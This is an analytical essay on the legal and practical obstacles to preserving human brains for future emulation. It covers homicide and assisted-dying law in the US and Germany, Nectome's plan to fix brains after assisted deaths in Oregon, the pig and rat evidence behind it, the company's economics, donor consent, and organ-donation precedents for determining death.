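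Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, make the best case that a person can survive preservation. They argue that preservation pauses a life, and that a person is not dead while the information in the brain could still, in principle, be recovered and restored in a working form, which could include a computer. Surgeons already stop the circulation of deeply cooled patients during some operations, and nobody calls it killing. Doctors have also changed how they determine death before. *Defining Death* explains that they stopped treating a missing pulse as sufficient to declare death once resuscitation and heart transplants became routine.

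The argument works less well for emulation than for cryonics, because cryonicists hope to restart the same brain and destructive scanning leaves no brain to restart. The donor's circulation and brain function have ended permanently, however accurately the emulation has the donor's memories. A judge could accept, for the sake of argument, that the emulation is the same person as the donor and still find that the team killed a living human being, which is all the homicide charge depends on.

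Suppose a future scanner left the donor unharmed, and the emulation was already running in the next room when someone shot the donor. No court would acquit the killer on the ground that a copy survived, so the existence of a faithful emulation cannot by itself make a killing lawful. Someone who believes the donor survives as the emulation could reply that destructive scanning never produces two people at once, so nobody is lost. Some philosophers would find this persuasive, but as a rule of criminal law it would make the team's guilt depend on whether they destroyed the original before or after they started the copy.

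The timing of a trial would also hurt the defence, because the jury would probably hear the case long before any working emulation existed and would have only a fixed brain and a promise of future emulation as evidence. Minerva and Sandberg stress that the doctor intends to extend life. That might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, or a judge to reduce the sentence, but a good motive does not cancel the intention to stop someone's heart. The defence would be more credible if emulations of people preserved after legal death were already running. A legislature could then reconsider the definition of death without anyone having broken the law first.

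### What changed after 1992

In 1996 a federal appeals court found that terminally ill adults had a constitutional right to hasten death with a doctor's help, which made Donaldson's claim look much stronger. The Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997). The majority protected only rights "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", and found that Anglo-American law had condemned assisting suicide for over 700 years. A right to have one's living brain scanned would fail this test. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but saw room for further debate about how far states may punish assisted suicide.

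In *Glucksberg*, the Supreme Court upheld Washington's ban on assisted dying but left states free to legalise it. Washington did so by popular vote in 2008, following Oregon. An Alcor case report describes a 67-year-old man with cancer who had arranged for Alcor to preserve his head and used Washington's law in August 2020.

California's governor signed the End of Life Option Act on 5 October 2015. Later that month, according to Justia's summary of *Donorovich-Odonnell v. Harris*, the state's Court of Appeal rejected the argument that section 401 had never applied to doctors who prescribe lethal drugs. The change therefore came from the legislature, as the judges in Donaldson's case had said it should. The Act covers adults who have the capacity to decide and are likely to die within six months. They must take the drug themselves, and the Act expressly does not authorise lethal injection.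 A death under the Act does not count as suicide or homicide, which should remove the coroner's automatic reason to investigate.

This would have helped Donaldson with his fallback plan, but not in 1990, when his doctors still gave him about three years to live. By the time a patient with a brain tumour qualifies, they may have lost the mental capacity that the Act requires, along with much of the brain worth preserving. Minerva and Sandberg describe how Kim Suozzi, a young American with a brain tumour, stopped eating and drinking instead. She died after 11 days, and dying this way may itself make good preservation harder.

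Germany went much further. Section 217 of its criminal code had banned assisted suicide as a professionalised service. The law professor Justin Collings notes that the ban did not apply to individual doctors who helped their own patients. On 26 February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) struck the section down. The court derived a right to a self-determined death from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. The right covers healthy people as well as the ill, and includes accepting help from anyone willing to give it. The court added that voluntary help must be available in practice, but that nobody has to provide it.

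The ruling did not legalise killing on request, which section 216 of the same code still punishes with six months to five years in prison. In 2022 Germany's highest criminal court acquitted a woman who had injected her husband with insulin at his request, because he had controlled the course of his death as a whole. The court also suggested that section 216 might need an exception for people who are physically unable to end their own lives. A healthy donor could hardly use that exception, because they would be able to die without help, though not in the way emulation requires.

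### What a living or healthy volunteer would still need

Fixing the brain of a living person would require a statute that lets a medical team cause death by perfusion. An assisted-dying law, even one without a terminal-illness requirement, would be enough only if it covered this method and allowed someone other than the patient to carry it out. The statute would also have to prevent an autopsy from destroying the brain.

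Informed consent would also be difficult to establish. A volunteer who firmly believes they will wake up as a program may not understand that they are agreeing to die. Lawmakers could require volunteers to accept in writing that the procedure will kill them and may produce nothing.

Even Minerva and Sandberg, who favour early preservation for the terminally ill, would probably turn healthy young people away. By their rule, the good years a person gives up should be fewer than the years they might gain multiplied by the chance of success. With a 1% chance of gaining 80 years, a patient could reasonably sacrifice up to 0.8 of a year (they write eight, apparently an arithmetic error). At the same odds, a healthy person with 40 good years left would have to stand to gain more than 4,000.

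A healthy volunteer in Germany could instead die by lawful assisted suicide and have a team fix the brain afterwards. This avoids the homicide problem but brings back Donaldson's difficulty with the coroner. German authorities treat an assisted suicide as an unnatural death, so the police must inform a prosecutor, who has to release the body before burial. The team could lose the brain if it waited for that release, but could be accused of tampering with evidence if it pumped in fixative sooner. Prosecutors would have to agree in advance on what evidence they need and how to collect it within minutes.

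That would be a much smaller change than an exception to homicide law. If fixation a few minutes after death preserves the brain almost as well, legislators have little reason to let anyone perform it on living people.

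## Nectome in Oregon: preserving a brain after an assisted death

Nectome, the company Aurelia Song co-founded, is trying to make fixation after death good enough that nobody has a reason to start it before death. Its laboratory is in Vancouver, Washington, across the river from Portland, Oregon, and it plans to preserve people who die under Oregon's assisted-dying law. Borys Wróbel, its chief scientist, spent almost three years looking into the Netherlands, Belgium and Spain, where doctors may inject the lethal drug. The company then decided the American Northwest was an easier place to begin.

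### A prize-winning method that needed a living patient

Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published the underlying technique, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in 2015. Neuroscientists could already fix a brain almost perfectly, but they had no proven way to keep it for a century. Cryonicists could store tissue almost indefinitely in the cold, but the cryoprotectants they used to prevent ice also drew water out of the cells and crushed them. Song first fixed the brain with glutaraldehyde so that the cells held their shape while she added cryoprotectant slowly, over hours, and then she cooled the brain. She also needed a chemical to open the blood-brain barrier, because otherwise even a very long perfusion left the tissue dehydrated.

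In 2018 the method won a prize for preserving the synaptic connections across an entire pig brain in a form that could last for centuries (Brain Preservation Foundation, *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*). Hayworth, who co-founded the foundation, watched Song work for three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them, and imaged randomly chosen pieces himself. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), a review of the main methods, found that no other technique had both preserved a mammal's connectome and had an accepted argument that the result would last 100 years. Jordan Sparks, who co-wrote the review, runs a rival organisation, which makes this favourable finding more credible.

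But the pumps had to take over while the animal's heart was still beating. Nectome proposed a similar procedure for people in March 2018, when it emerged from Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups. It planned to anaesthetise terminally ill clients, connect them to a heart-lung machine and pump in the fixative. The company believed that California's End of Life Option Act allowed this, even though the act excludes lethal injection. Song told *MIT Technology Review* that the service would be "100 percent fatal", and the magazine put the phrase in its headline. Twenty-five people had paid a refundable $10,000 to join a waiting list, including Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI.

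The MIT Media Lab had a share in one of Nectome's federal grants through the neuroscientist Edward Boyden, and it ended its involvement that April. It said neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method preserves all the molecules that matter for memory, or whether anyone could ever recreate a person's consciousness. Both questions remain open, and neither is about the law. Many news reports misreported the lab's statement as a condemnation by the whole of MIT. Song then spent years adapting the method so that it could start after legal death.

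### What Oregon's Act covers

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI-safety organisation), visited Nectome in March 2026 and published a detailed account of its plans. He likes the company and bought two of its discount cards, but he criticised its business sense at length. The table compares the plan he described with Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which voters approved in 1994.

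| Step | Nectome's plan | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | The client stays in Oregon for a few weeks | Patients no longer have to live in Oregon |
| Diagnosis | The client sees two physicians there | Both must find that an incurable disease will probably cause death within six months, and that the patient is capable and acting voluntarily |
| Requests | The client asks twice aloud and once in writing | The spoken requests must be 15 days apart, and the prescription must come at least 48 hours after the written one. Patients likely to die sooner can skip the wait |
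| Drug | The client drinks it in a converted house, with family nearby | The Act does not authorise lethal injection, and the patient may change their mind at any time |
| Declaration of death | A nurse practitioner from the client's own care team monitors the heartbeat and declares death | No clinician has to be present |
| Fixation | A team in the next room opens the chest and connects pumps to the heart's arteries | Silent |
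| Storage | The body can go to an open-casket funeral, then into a freezer at about −32°C | Silent |
| Handover | A separate nonprofit takes custody, with a fund to pay for storage | Silent |

The residency rule was the last obstacle for most potential clients. An Oregon doctor challenged it in court in 2021, the state agreed the next year to stop enforcing it, and legislators removed it in 2023. Vermont is the only other state to have removed its residency rule. A client from Texas or France can now use the Act if they are well enough to travel and stay through the waiting period.

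The Act states that it does not authorise "lethal injection, mercy killing or active euthanasia". The company's surgeons therefore cannot cause the death themselves, as they did with the prize-winning pig. They also cannot ask a doctor to inject the drug, although an injection would make the time of death much more predictable.

On the other hand, as in California, a death under the Act is not suicide or homicide, so a medical examiner has no automatic reason to take the body. A German case shows why this matters. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor neurons. She had agreed to have a university hospital in Erlangen preserve her brain, and she died by assisted suicide at home. German law required an official release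 before the hospital could remove her brain, which it did 20 hours after she died. Some synapses were still visible under an electron microscope, but the tissue around them was full of holes. Two other patients' brains were removed more than 24 hours after death and had visibly begun to break down.

The Act invalidates any contract term that would influence whether somebody requests the drug or withdraws the request. Nectome therefore cannot oblige a customer to go through with an assisted death, and a financial penalty for backing out would probably be void. Under the Act, taking the drug also has no effect on a life insurance policy, so a customer could use one to pay for preservation.

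Wróbel emphasises the separation between the company and the death. In *Huge leap for brain preservation*, he says an independent doctor would prescribe the drug and surgery would begin only once it was legal. Harms expects Nectome to give clients a list of doctors comfortable with both assisted dying and the company. A doctor who gets regular referrals from such a list has some reason to stay on it, and so may be less independent of Nectome in practice.

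The Act does not cover what anyone may do with the body afterwards, but other Oregon laws do. The state licenses embalmers and organisations that collect bodies for research. Nectome's procedure resembles the work of both, so the company would probably need one of these licences or a partner that has one.

### From the last drink to the first fixative

Song's experiments on rats convinced her that perfusion has to begin within 12 minutes of death. After that, the smallest blood vessels start to close and some regions of the brain receive no fixative. The client should also take a blood thinner such as heparin beforehand to prevent clots.

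| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The client drinks the drug |
| A few minutes | The client falls asleep and their breathing slows |
| About 50 minutes, but sometimes hours | The heart stops and the nurse practitioner declares death |
| 4.5 to 7 minutes after the heart stops | The pumps are connected, if surgeons start at once and work as fast as they do on pigs |
| 12 minutes after the heart stops | Song's limit for starting to wash out the blood |
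| 14 minutes after the heart stops | The latest start that has worked in a pig |
| Many hours later | The fixative and cryoprotectant have reached their final concentrations (the whole process took nine hours in a rat) |

If surgery takes seven minutes, five minutes remain for the nurse practitioner to confirm that the heart has stopped, declare death and let the team move the body. At Song's record speed, seven and a half minutes would remain. Transplant surgeons often wait five minutes after the heart stops before they touch a donor, and the same wait here would use up most or all of the remaining time.

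The wait before death is harder to plan for. Song says the 12-minute limit applies after a quick death in which breathing fails. A client who takes hours to die may have too little oxygen in the brain for much of that time, so damage could begin well before the 12 minutes start.

### Five pigs

The main evidence that the new version works is a preprint by Nectome's scientists. Its abstract, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, reports "connectomically traceable whole brains" from pigs and a window of about 14 minutes. A brain is traceable if someone can follow every synapse back to the neurons it connects.

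The team used five pigs, and the first two attempts failed. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives their delays as 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. One critical reader of the preprint blamed misplaced tubes, which would also explain why the perfusions started so late. The other three attempts succeeded, including one that began after 13.8 minutes. The limit for pigs could therefore be anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, and it could vary between pigs.

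Nobody can yet image a whole pig brain in enough detail to trace its fibres, so the researchers used light microscopes to check whether fixative had reached large areas of tissue, and three-dimensional electron microscopy to see whether they could follow the fibres in small samples. The claim about whole brains is a reasonable inference from those samples, since poor perfusion leaves obvious white gaps under a light microscope, but three animals are too few to show how often the procedure would fail.

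Critics also object that the company selling the procedure ran the experiments, and Nectome has responded by inviting outsiders to check its work. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, watched the team preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. He picked brain slices at random and had a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received. Because Critch chose the slices, the result is good evidence that Nectome did not just select its best pictures, but it comes from a single rat.

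I think the most serious objection is that the pigs were young and healthy and had not swallowed the drugs a client would take. Many clients will be old, with narrowed arteries, and will have been ill for weeks. When Harms raised this with Song, she did not seem to have a good answer. He gave a 45% chance that full perfusion would be impossible in at least a quarter of cases, and he expected the company to lose significant parts of many early clients' brains while it gained experience.

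In the best human result so far, Song perfused the body of a 46-year-old man with ALS who had donated it to research and died with medical assistance, but she could not start until about 90 minutes after his death. She calls his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think the tissue was traceable, and some regions had received no fixative. The delay was more than seven times her own limit, so the case suggests that speed is necessary but doesn't show that it is enough.

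A review by Kalfus and colleagues, who include Wróbel and another Nectome staff member, suggests the limit may be less sharp. It covered 60 studies with 192 experimental groups, only three of them human. Perfusion worsened quickly as the delay increased, but there was no consistent cut-off across the studies, and some reported at least partial perfusion after 30 or even 60 minutes. Partial perfusion could be useful to brain banks, which often need only samples, but an emulation needs the whole brain, so missing a tenth of it would be a serious failure.

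### Nobody has gone first yet

As of December 2026, Nectome does not appear to have preserved a client after an assisted death. When Harms visited in March, the company had never performed the procedure on a client and was still looking for a house near Portland to convert. It planned to preserve a dog as its first commercial case. In May, Hoodline's *portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reported a plan to invite volunteers within months, but the company has not announced that any volunteer has undergone the procedure. Alcor's 2020 client in Washington state died under an assisted-dying law, but Alcor used conventional cryonics, without fixation.

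Oregon's regulators do not seem to have responded publicly either, but that should give Nectome little reassurance. The Oregon Health Authority collects reports on assisted deaths and publishes statistics about them, but the Act gives it no procedure for approving a business like this in advance. The state medical board could still discipline a doctor whose prognosis looked careless, and a prosecutor could ask whether the surgeons started too soon. The second risk is greater because, according to Hoodline, the preservation researcher Brian Wowk argues that declaring death when blood flow stops is a practical decision rather than a strict biological boundary. Officials will probably take a position only after the first client has died, so that client will have to decide without knowing what it is.

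### How many clients Nectome needs

Nectome's list price is $250,000. Harms estimates that $30,000 of this would go into the storage fund and that the procedure itself costs about $50,000, which leaves $170,000 per client. He estimates the company's fixed costs, such as research, lawyers, marketing and offices, at $1.85 million a year. Nectome would break even at about 11 clients a year (1,850,000 ÷ 170,000 ≈ 10.9).

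Eleven preservations a year is about twice what either of the two largest cryonics organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, has averaged over half a century (about five a year each). Nectome sold some preservations in advance for $100,000 in the spring of 2026. At that price it keeps only $20,000 per client and would need 93 clients a year instead of eleven.

It also sold a $20,000 discount card, which takes 10% off the list price immediately and another 9% for every year the holder waits, so the preservation is free after ten years. If Harms's costs are right and the company invests the $20,000 at 7% a year after inflation, it loses money on any card used after about eight years, and around $40,000 on a card used at year ten. The cards bring in cash now but create a liability later, which is a risky way to fund a company whose customers need it to last.

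Harms thought Nectome had about $750,000 in the bank at the start of 2026 and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year. Song told him that two dogs a month would keep it viable. At roughly $50,000 a pet, that would bring in $1.2 million a year, so the arithmetic is plausible if the work itself costs little.

Legal risk could change these figures. Harms suggested allowing $30,000 per client for a 6% chance of a lawsuit costing $500,000, although he thought a larger company could set aside much less. Including the $30,000 raises the break-even point from 11 clients a year to 14. A criminal investigation of an early case would be much worse, because it could stop sales altogether.

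The storage fund is supposed to be about 100 times the annual cost of storage, so that the nonprofit can spend 1% a year and let the rest grow. It will not pay for an emulation. If $30,000 grew at 6% a year after inflation and storage costs, it would be worth about $550,000 after 50 years, whereas Schons extrapolated a cost of $100 billion for the first human connectome. Nectome says its price also includes some money for revival, but a client is betting that scanning will become vastly cheaper or that someone else will want to pay.

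The fund is also based on the assumption that a fixed brain will keep at −32°C, which is much warmer and cheaper than the liquid nitrogen that cryonics organisations use. To test durability, Song put half of the rat's brain in an oven at 60°C for 12 hours, and it looked almost identical to the half she had kept cold. She counts this as at least a week at room temperature, which fits the rule of thumb that chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 degrees. By the same rule, the test is equivalent to only about ten months in the freezer. Reactions may slow more than that, but the preprint's suggestion that a brain could last for thousands of years is based on theory.

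### Sparks Brain Preservation and the ordinary death

Jordan Sparks's nonprofit, Sparks Brain Preservation in Salem, Oregon, accepts people after ordinary deaths, sometimes days later. By the spring of 2026 it had preserved 21 people and 11 pets. Its *Services* lists a standard price of $45,000, or $36,000 for long-term members, which includes flying technicians to a funeral home anywhere in the continental United States. Where possible, the technicians perfuse the brain through the arteries in the neck, then remove it and store it refrigerated in fixative. If too much time has passed, they skip the perfusion and let the chemicals soak in from outside.

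Sparks also encourages clients who qualify to come to Oregon for an assisted death, because it then receives a fresher brain. But it doesn't depend on the Act, and most of its clients will never need the prognosis from two physicians that the Act requires.

Nectome and Sparks disagree about how well a brain must be preserved. Nectome wants a brain that experts can trace with today's microscopes. A scientist at Sparks thinks that standard is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, because future scanners might use the distinctive mix of molecules in each cell to reconnect fibres that now look broken. He concedes that Sparks has not yet found a way to preserve the connections reliably throughout an entire human brain. He also says that no organisation has met the standard Hayworth's foundation set in 2018, which requires published tests of the complete procedure before anyone offers it as a medical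 service.

How much assisted-dying law matters for emulation depends on who is right. If Song is right about the 12 minutes, the first good donors will come almost entirely from places where a patient can schedule their death. If Sparks is right that later scanners can make up for the damage, a donor could die in any state and the Oregon Act would be only a convenience. The images of human brains preserved late support Song's view for now. Like emulation itself, Sparks's reply depends on technology that nobody has built.

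### What donors can ask for

Nectome plans to interview each client before the death. One interview would check that the client understands the risks and is able to consent. Others would record what they want to happen later:

- Do they want to be among the first people revived, or to wait until the method has a track record?
- If uploading becomes possible before biological revival, do they want to be uploaded?
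- Are there countries their remains should never enter?
- Should someone cremate them if war, tyranny or AI seems likely to make revival worse than death?

These are sensible questions, and the answer to the second gives a future laboratory much better evidence of consent than a general donation form. But a client who agrees to uploading has not said how accurate the emulation must be, how many copies anyone may run, or what should happen to a failed first attempt. Because the scan destroys the brain, a client who would accept uploading only as a last resort also needs to say how long the nonprofit should wait for an alternative.

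It is also unclear who would have to follow these wishes. The nonprofit meant to carry them out did not exist when Harms visited, and relatives or creditors might dispute its custody of the body. The instruction about cremation is especially difficult because someone would have to decide whether the world had become bad enough to act on it.

How a provider describes the chances of revival also affects consent. Song has written that her method preserves all the information needed for revival. The Erlangen hospital tells patients only that people speculate about reading memories or restoring brain function in the distant future. German and colleagues cite a survey in which American physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information for a possible recovery. A client who hears only Song's claim may think the main uncertainty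 has been resolved.

### Could selling preservation bring deaths forward?

Hoodline reports that ethicists worry that combining assisted dying with a paid service raises problems of consent and may not be what Oregon's voters intended. Nectome doesn't preserve people who die unexpectedly, which gives someone who would otherwise have waited for a natural death a reason to choose an assisted one. If the client has a brain disease, each week of delay may also destroy part of what they are paying to preserve.

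Nectome's sales model adds to the pressure. Customers can buy a preservation for somebody else, so a daughter might spend $100,000 on one for her dying father, who could then feel that changing his mind would waste her money. For organ donation, German and colleagues recommend that different professionals handle the patient's request to die and the donation, and that the request have final approval before anyone asks for consent to the donation. Nectome roughly reverses that order when it sells preservations years in advance.

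German and colleagues also give the best answer to the objection. If the law lets a competent adult choose a death after which the brain decays, it is hard to see why it should forbid the same death when the brain is preserved. A patient who chooses preservation gives up no more and might give up less. Their argument concerns the German constitution, but it fits Oregon too, since the Act requires an informed and voluntary decision but doesn't require a particular reason for it.

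The patient also has limited time to lose, since anyone who qualifies is supposed to have less than six months to live. Under Minerva and Sandberg's rule, someone could give up more than that for a 1% chance of 80 more years. Many people would put the chance lower, but someone who accepts that figure is not obviously irrational.

This answer depends on an accurate prognosis, and Donaldson outlived his by 13 years. Harms advises people who want preservation to shop around for pessimistic doctors because, he says, most doctors overestimate how long their patients will live. He may be right about the average, but a patient who keeps looking until two doctors agree will tend to find doctors who underestimate it.

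The Act makes it a serious felony to use coercion or undue influence to get a patient to request the drug. General advertising probably doesn't count, but a salesperson who urged a particular patient to make the request would risk prosecution. Nectome could reduce the pressure on patients by keeping no list of doctors and by promising a full refund to anyone who changes their mind or dies naturally first. The refunds would be expensive for a company this short of cash.

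## Organ donation after assisted death: the closest legal precedent

Surgeons in Belgium, the Netherlands and Canada already operate on people within minutes of an assisted death to remove organs for transplant. They work in ordinary hospitals under published guidance. Nectome wants to preserve brains on roughly the same schedule, so this practice is the best available evidence of how the law might treat brain fixation after an assisted death.

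Belgian surgeons carried out the first organ donation after assisted death in 2005, according to *Results of Kidney Transplantation from Donors Following Euthanasia in the Netherlands*. Dutch surgeons followed in 2012 and surgeons in Quebec in 2017. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) counts 189 Dutch donors since 2012, with the yearly number rising from 13 in 2022 to 34 in 2025. *Deceased organ and tissue donation after medical assistance in dying* (Wiebe, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) counts 155 Canadian donors between 2016 and 2021.

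These numbers are small compared with the 9,068 euthanasia deaths in the Netherlands in 2023. Most patients who choose euthanasia have cancer, which rules out organ donation. *Directed Organ Donation After Euthanasia* cites Belgian research in which only about 10% of euthanasia patients might have been medically eligible to donate. Cancer outside the brain doesn't prevent brain fixation, so in principle many more patients could follow the same schedule.

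Neither Canada nor the Netherlands needed a special statute to allow organ donation after assisted death. Dutch legislators drafted their euthanasia and organ donation laws independently, and neither law rules out combining the two, as *Organ Donation After Euthanasia in Patients Suffering From Psychiatric Disorders* notes. In Canada, patients started asking to donate and the legislation did not mention the subject, so Canadian Blood Services, the charity that coordinates donation nationally, wrote guidance in 2019. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to do work that the law does not address, but organ donation was already lawful and well regulated, whereas no law provides for fixing a brain so that someone can scan it later.

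### From request to surgery

Manders, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Organ donation after euthanasia starting at home*, describe the Dutch procedure in detail, and the Canadian guidance is similar. The steps come in this order:

1. Doctors decide whether the patient qualifies for an assisted death. In the Netherlands a second, independent doctor must also give an opinion.
2. Only after that does anyone ask the patient to consent to donation. A patient who later decides against donating keeps the right to an assisted death.
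3. Hospital staff test the organs, and the transplant system finds recipients.
4. The patient goes to a hospital, close to an operating theatre.
5. A clinician confirms that the patient still wants to die, then injects the drugs. In one group of Quebec donors, the heart stopped after 12.6 minutes on average.
6. Nobody touches the patient for about five minutes after the circulation stops.
7. A clinician from outside the transplant team declares death.
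8. In the Netherlands, the public prosecutor's permission to release the body must be in place.
9. Surgeons begin removing organs.

The eighth step is relevant to a problem that came up in California and Germany, where an official inquiry into the death could lead to the loss of the donor's brain. Dutch euthanasia counts as a non-natural death, so the coroner and the prosecutor are always involved, yet surgeons still recover usable organs. Prosecutors can evidently act quickly enough when they know the date of death in advance.

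Euthanasia followed by organ donation can start at the patient's home, as it had for thirteen Dutch patients by October 2025. The patient says goodbye there and the doctor gives a sedative. An anaesthetist then puts the patient under general anaesthesia and connects a ventilator, and an ambulance takes the patient to hospital for the lethal drugs. The doctor responsible for the euthanasia stays with the patient throughout.

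### Would fixation fit the same schedule?

The schedule, including the 4.5 to 7 minutes it takes to connect the pumps, has to fit within Song's 12 minutes. If surgeons start at the moment of declaration, whether they can finish in time depends on the length of the hands-off period.

| Hands-off period | Perfusion starts, with 4.5 minutes of surgery | Perfusion starts, with 7 minutes of surgery |
|---|---|---|
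| 2 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 24.5 minutes | 27 minutes |

A five-minute wait is barely workable. If the team also needs two minutes to examine and move the body, perfusion starts between 11.5 and 14 minutes, which is at or beyond the limit for all but the fastest surgeons. A ten-minute wait is too long. The required wait varies widely between countries. *Dilemmas concerning heart procurement in controlled donation after circulatory death* gives a range of 2 to 20 minutes, and some European protocols require 30.

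Reasonable evidence supports the five-minute figure. In a study of 631 patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, no heart restarted by itself later than 4 minutes and 20 seconds after it had stopped. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) reports that an international panel of about 40 experts agreed on five minutes as the minimum. A preservation team that waited less than five minutes would depart from the precedent it relies on.

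The team could save time by preparing more before the death. *Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) use in controlled donation* (Miñambres, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that another panel recommended giving donors a blood thinner and placing guidewires in their blood vessels before death, where local law permits. With tubes already in place, a pump could start almost as soon as a clinician had declared death. But Nectome plans to open the chest, so it would have to test whether fixative pumped in from the groin reaches the whole brain. It would also have to persuade a prosecutor that inserting the tubes was mere preparation. Procaccio's panel ruled out interventions expected to cause death, and inserting a tube into a blood vessel isn't expected to do so.

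Oregon's rule that patients must take the drug themselves is a bigger difficulty. Kantianis, Opdam and D'Costa (2026), in *Organ Donation After Oral Ingestion of a Voluntary Assisted Dying Substance*, describe the first person known to have donated organs after drinking the lethal drug, a 55-year-old woman in the Australian state of Victoria with motor neuron disease. Several health professionals had told her it was impossible, so she contacted the donation agency herself. Her death followed this course:

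| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | She drinks the drug in an intensive care unit |
| 14:30 | Her blood oxygen saturation has fallen below 50% |
| 14:54 | The electrical activity of her heart stops |
| 14:59 | Doctors declare death after five minutes of observation |

Surgeons transplanted her kidneys and lungs but rejected her liver because she had taken too long to die. The 24 minutes between the fall in oxygen and her last heartbeat would be worrying in a brain donor, because the brain uses energy about ten times as fast as the rest of the body, weight for weight. Song's 12 minutes apply only if death is quick, and Oregon's patients typically take longer to die than this woman did. This is one case, and nobody examined her brain with preservation in mind, but it suggests that an injection would help a preservation team more than faster surgery would.

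Her doctors changed their guidelines afterwards. They had relied on an electrocardiogram, which can keep showing electrical activity after the heart has stopped pumping, so the five-minute count may start late. A pressure sensor inside an artery detects more precisely when the heart stops pumping, and they now use one routinely. Procaccio's panel recommended the same sensor and advised against relying only on a stethoscope or a pulse check. A nurse practitioner in Nectome's converted house would need similar equipment to avoid delays that damage the brain.

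### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

Most American death statutes, like California's, require the loss of circulation to be "irreversible". Five minutes after a heart stops, the loss is often still reversible. Doctors might be able to restart the heart, and hearts donated after that interval beat again in their recipients.

Doctors establish only that the loss of circulation is "permanent", which Procaccio and colleagues define as a loss that will not reverse by itself and that nobody will reverse by intervening. The loss would be "irreversible" only if nobody could restart the circulation. A patient who has refused resuscitation can meet the permanent standard within five minutes.

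Parent and Turi (2020) argue that legislators should replace "irreversible" with "permanent" in the statute. Procaccio's panel also favoured permanence, and wanted to define death as the permanent absence of brain function, whatever the cause. *What Is Death?* explains that statutes usually require doctors to determine death by accepted medical standards, which already use permanence. Hospitals rely on this requirement until legislatures change the wording.

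This gives Nectome a fairly good defence. If a prosecutor argued that a client was still alive five minutes after the heart stopped, because someone could have restarted it, the same argument would mean that transplant surgeons operate on living people. Those surgeons follow the "dead donor rule", under which taking organs must not cause the donor's death. Procaccio's panel agreed that surgeons respect this rule when they begin after a lawful euthanasia death. It also agreed that nobody may start earlier, even if the donor consents, so the precedent doesn't help someone who, like Donaldson, wants preservation to begin before death.

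Wowk (2022), in *Matters of Life and Death*, argues that declaring death is a practical decision. He notes that a stopped heart is treated as an emergency if the patient wants resuscitation but as a death if the patient has refused it, even though nothing in their bodies differs. He writes that biology contains no specific moment of death and that an organ donor's brain is still viable when surgery begins. He reports that some transplant teams have waited as little as 75 seconds after the heart stopped.

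Wowk, writing in Alcor's magazine, wants readers to conclude that cryonics patients may not be dead. Transplant specialists would reject that conclusion, but their own difficulties in determining death support much of his description. Procaccio's panel agreed on the five-minute wait and the principle of permanence, but not on what further examination, if any, should confirm death. If the moment of death is partly a matter of choice, a legislature can also choose a later one, and a 20-minute wait would end high-quality preservation even without a ban.

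According to Wowk, one issue in the lawsuit that established the legality of cryonics in California was that a hospital might consider a patient dead enough to go to the morgue but not dead enough for a cryonics team to start work at the bedside. A judge ordered the hospital to let the team use a portable resuscitator.

The permanent standard also creates a problem for a company that tells clients it hopes to revive them, because the standard requires that nobody will restore the lost function. But a court would probably dismiss revival as too speculative to count. Emulation avoids the problem because the donor's brain never works again, even if a program later does what the brain used to do.

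### Blood flow to the brain after death

Transplant surgeons have been arguing about a technique called normothermic regional perfusion. After the declaration of death, they pump warm, oxygenated blood through the donor's abdomen, or the chest and abdomen, so that the organs recover before removal. Recipients of these organs tend to do better. But if a doctor declared death because circulation had stopped permanently, restarting it seems to contradict the declaration.

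The ethics committee of the American transplant network found "serious ethical concerns" that the technique breaks the dead donor rule (OPTN, 2023). A later version of the paper also raises the possibility that donors could feel something once circulation resumes (OPTN, 2024). Surgeons who use the technique answer that they block the arteries to the brain, so it gets no blood and the donor stays dead.

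Transplant teams disagree about how to block the arteries to the brain. Some have argued that clamping them is enough. British and Spanish teams also cut the vessels beyond the clamp and let them drain, so that any stray blood escapes before it can build up pressure in the brain. A Spanish study that measured pressure in the arteries at the base of the brain supports this approach, and American rules now also require this drainage. Miñambres and colleagues found strong support for the technique itself, but they acknowledge that their panel was made up of experienced users, which probably biased the result.

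Fixation appears to break these rules directly, since it sends fluid to the brain, the one organ whose circulation transplant surgeons must cut off. The wording could also cover fixation, because Miñambres and colleagues define functional perfusion as the passage of blood "or other perfusates" that exchange oxygen, solutes or nutrients with an organ's cells, and glutaraldehyde is a solute that reaches the cells.

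The reason for the rule doesn't apply to the fixative itself, however. During regional perfusion, surgeons keep blood away from the brain because blood might restart it, which would show that the donor was not permanently dead. Fixative cannot restart a brain. It makes a permanent loss of function irreversible, which satisfies even the stricter standard. A cautious hospital lawyer might still object because of the rule's wording.

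The fluid that washes out the blood beforehand needs more care. If it carried oxygen, it could briefly restart some of the brain's metabolism, and a critic could raise the same concern about sensation. Using a fluid without oxygen, while the client's body still contains high levels of sedatives, should avoid this.

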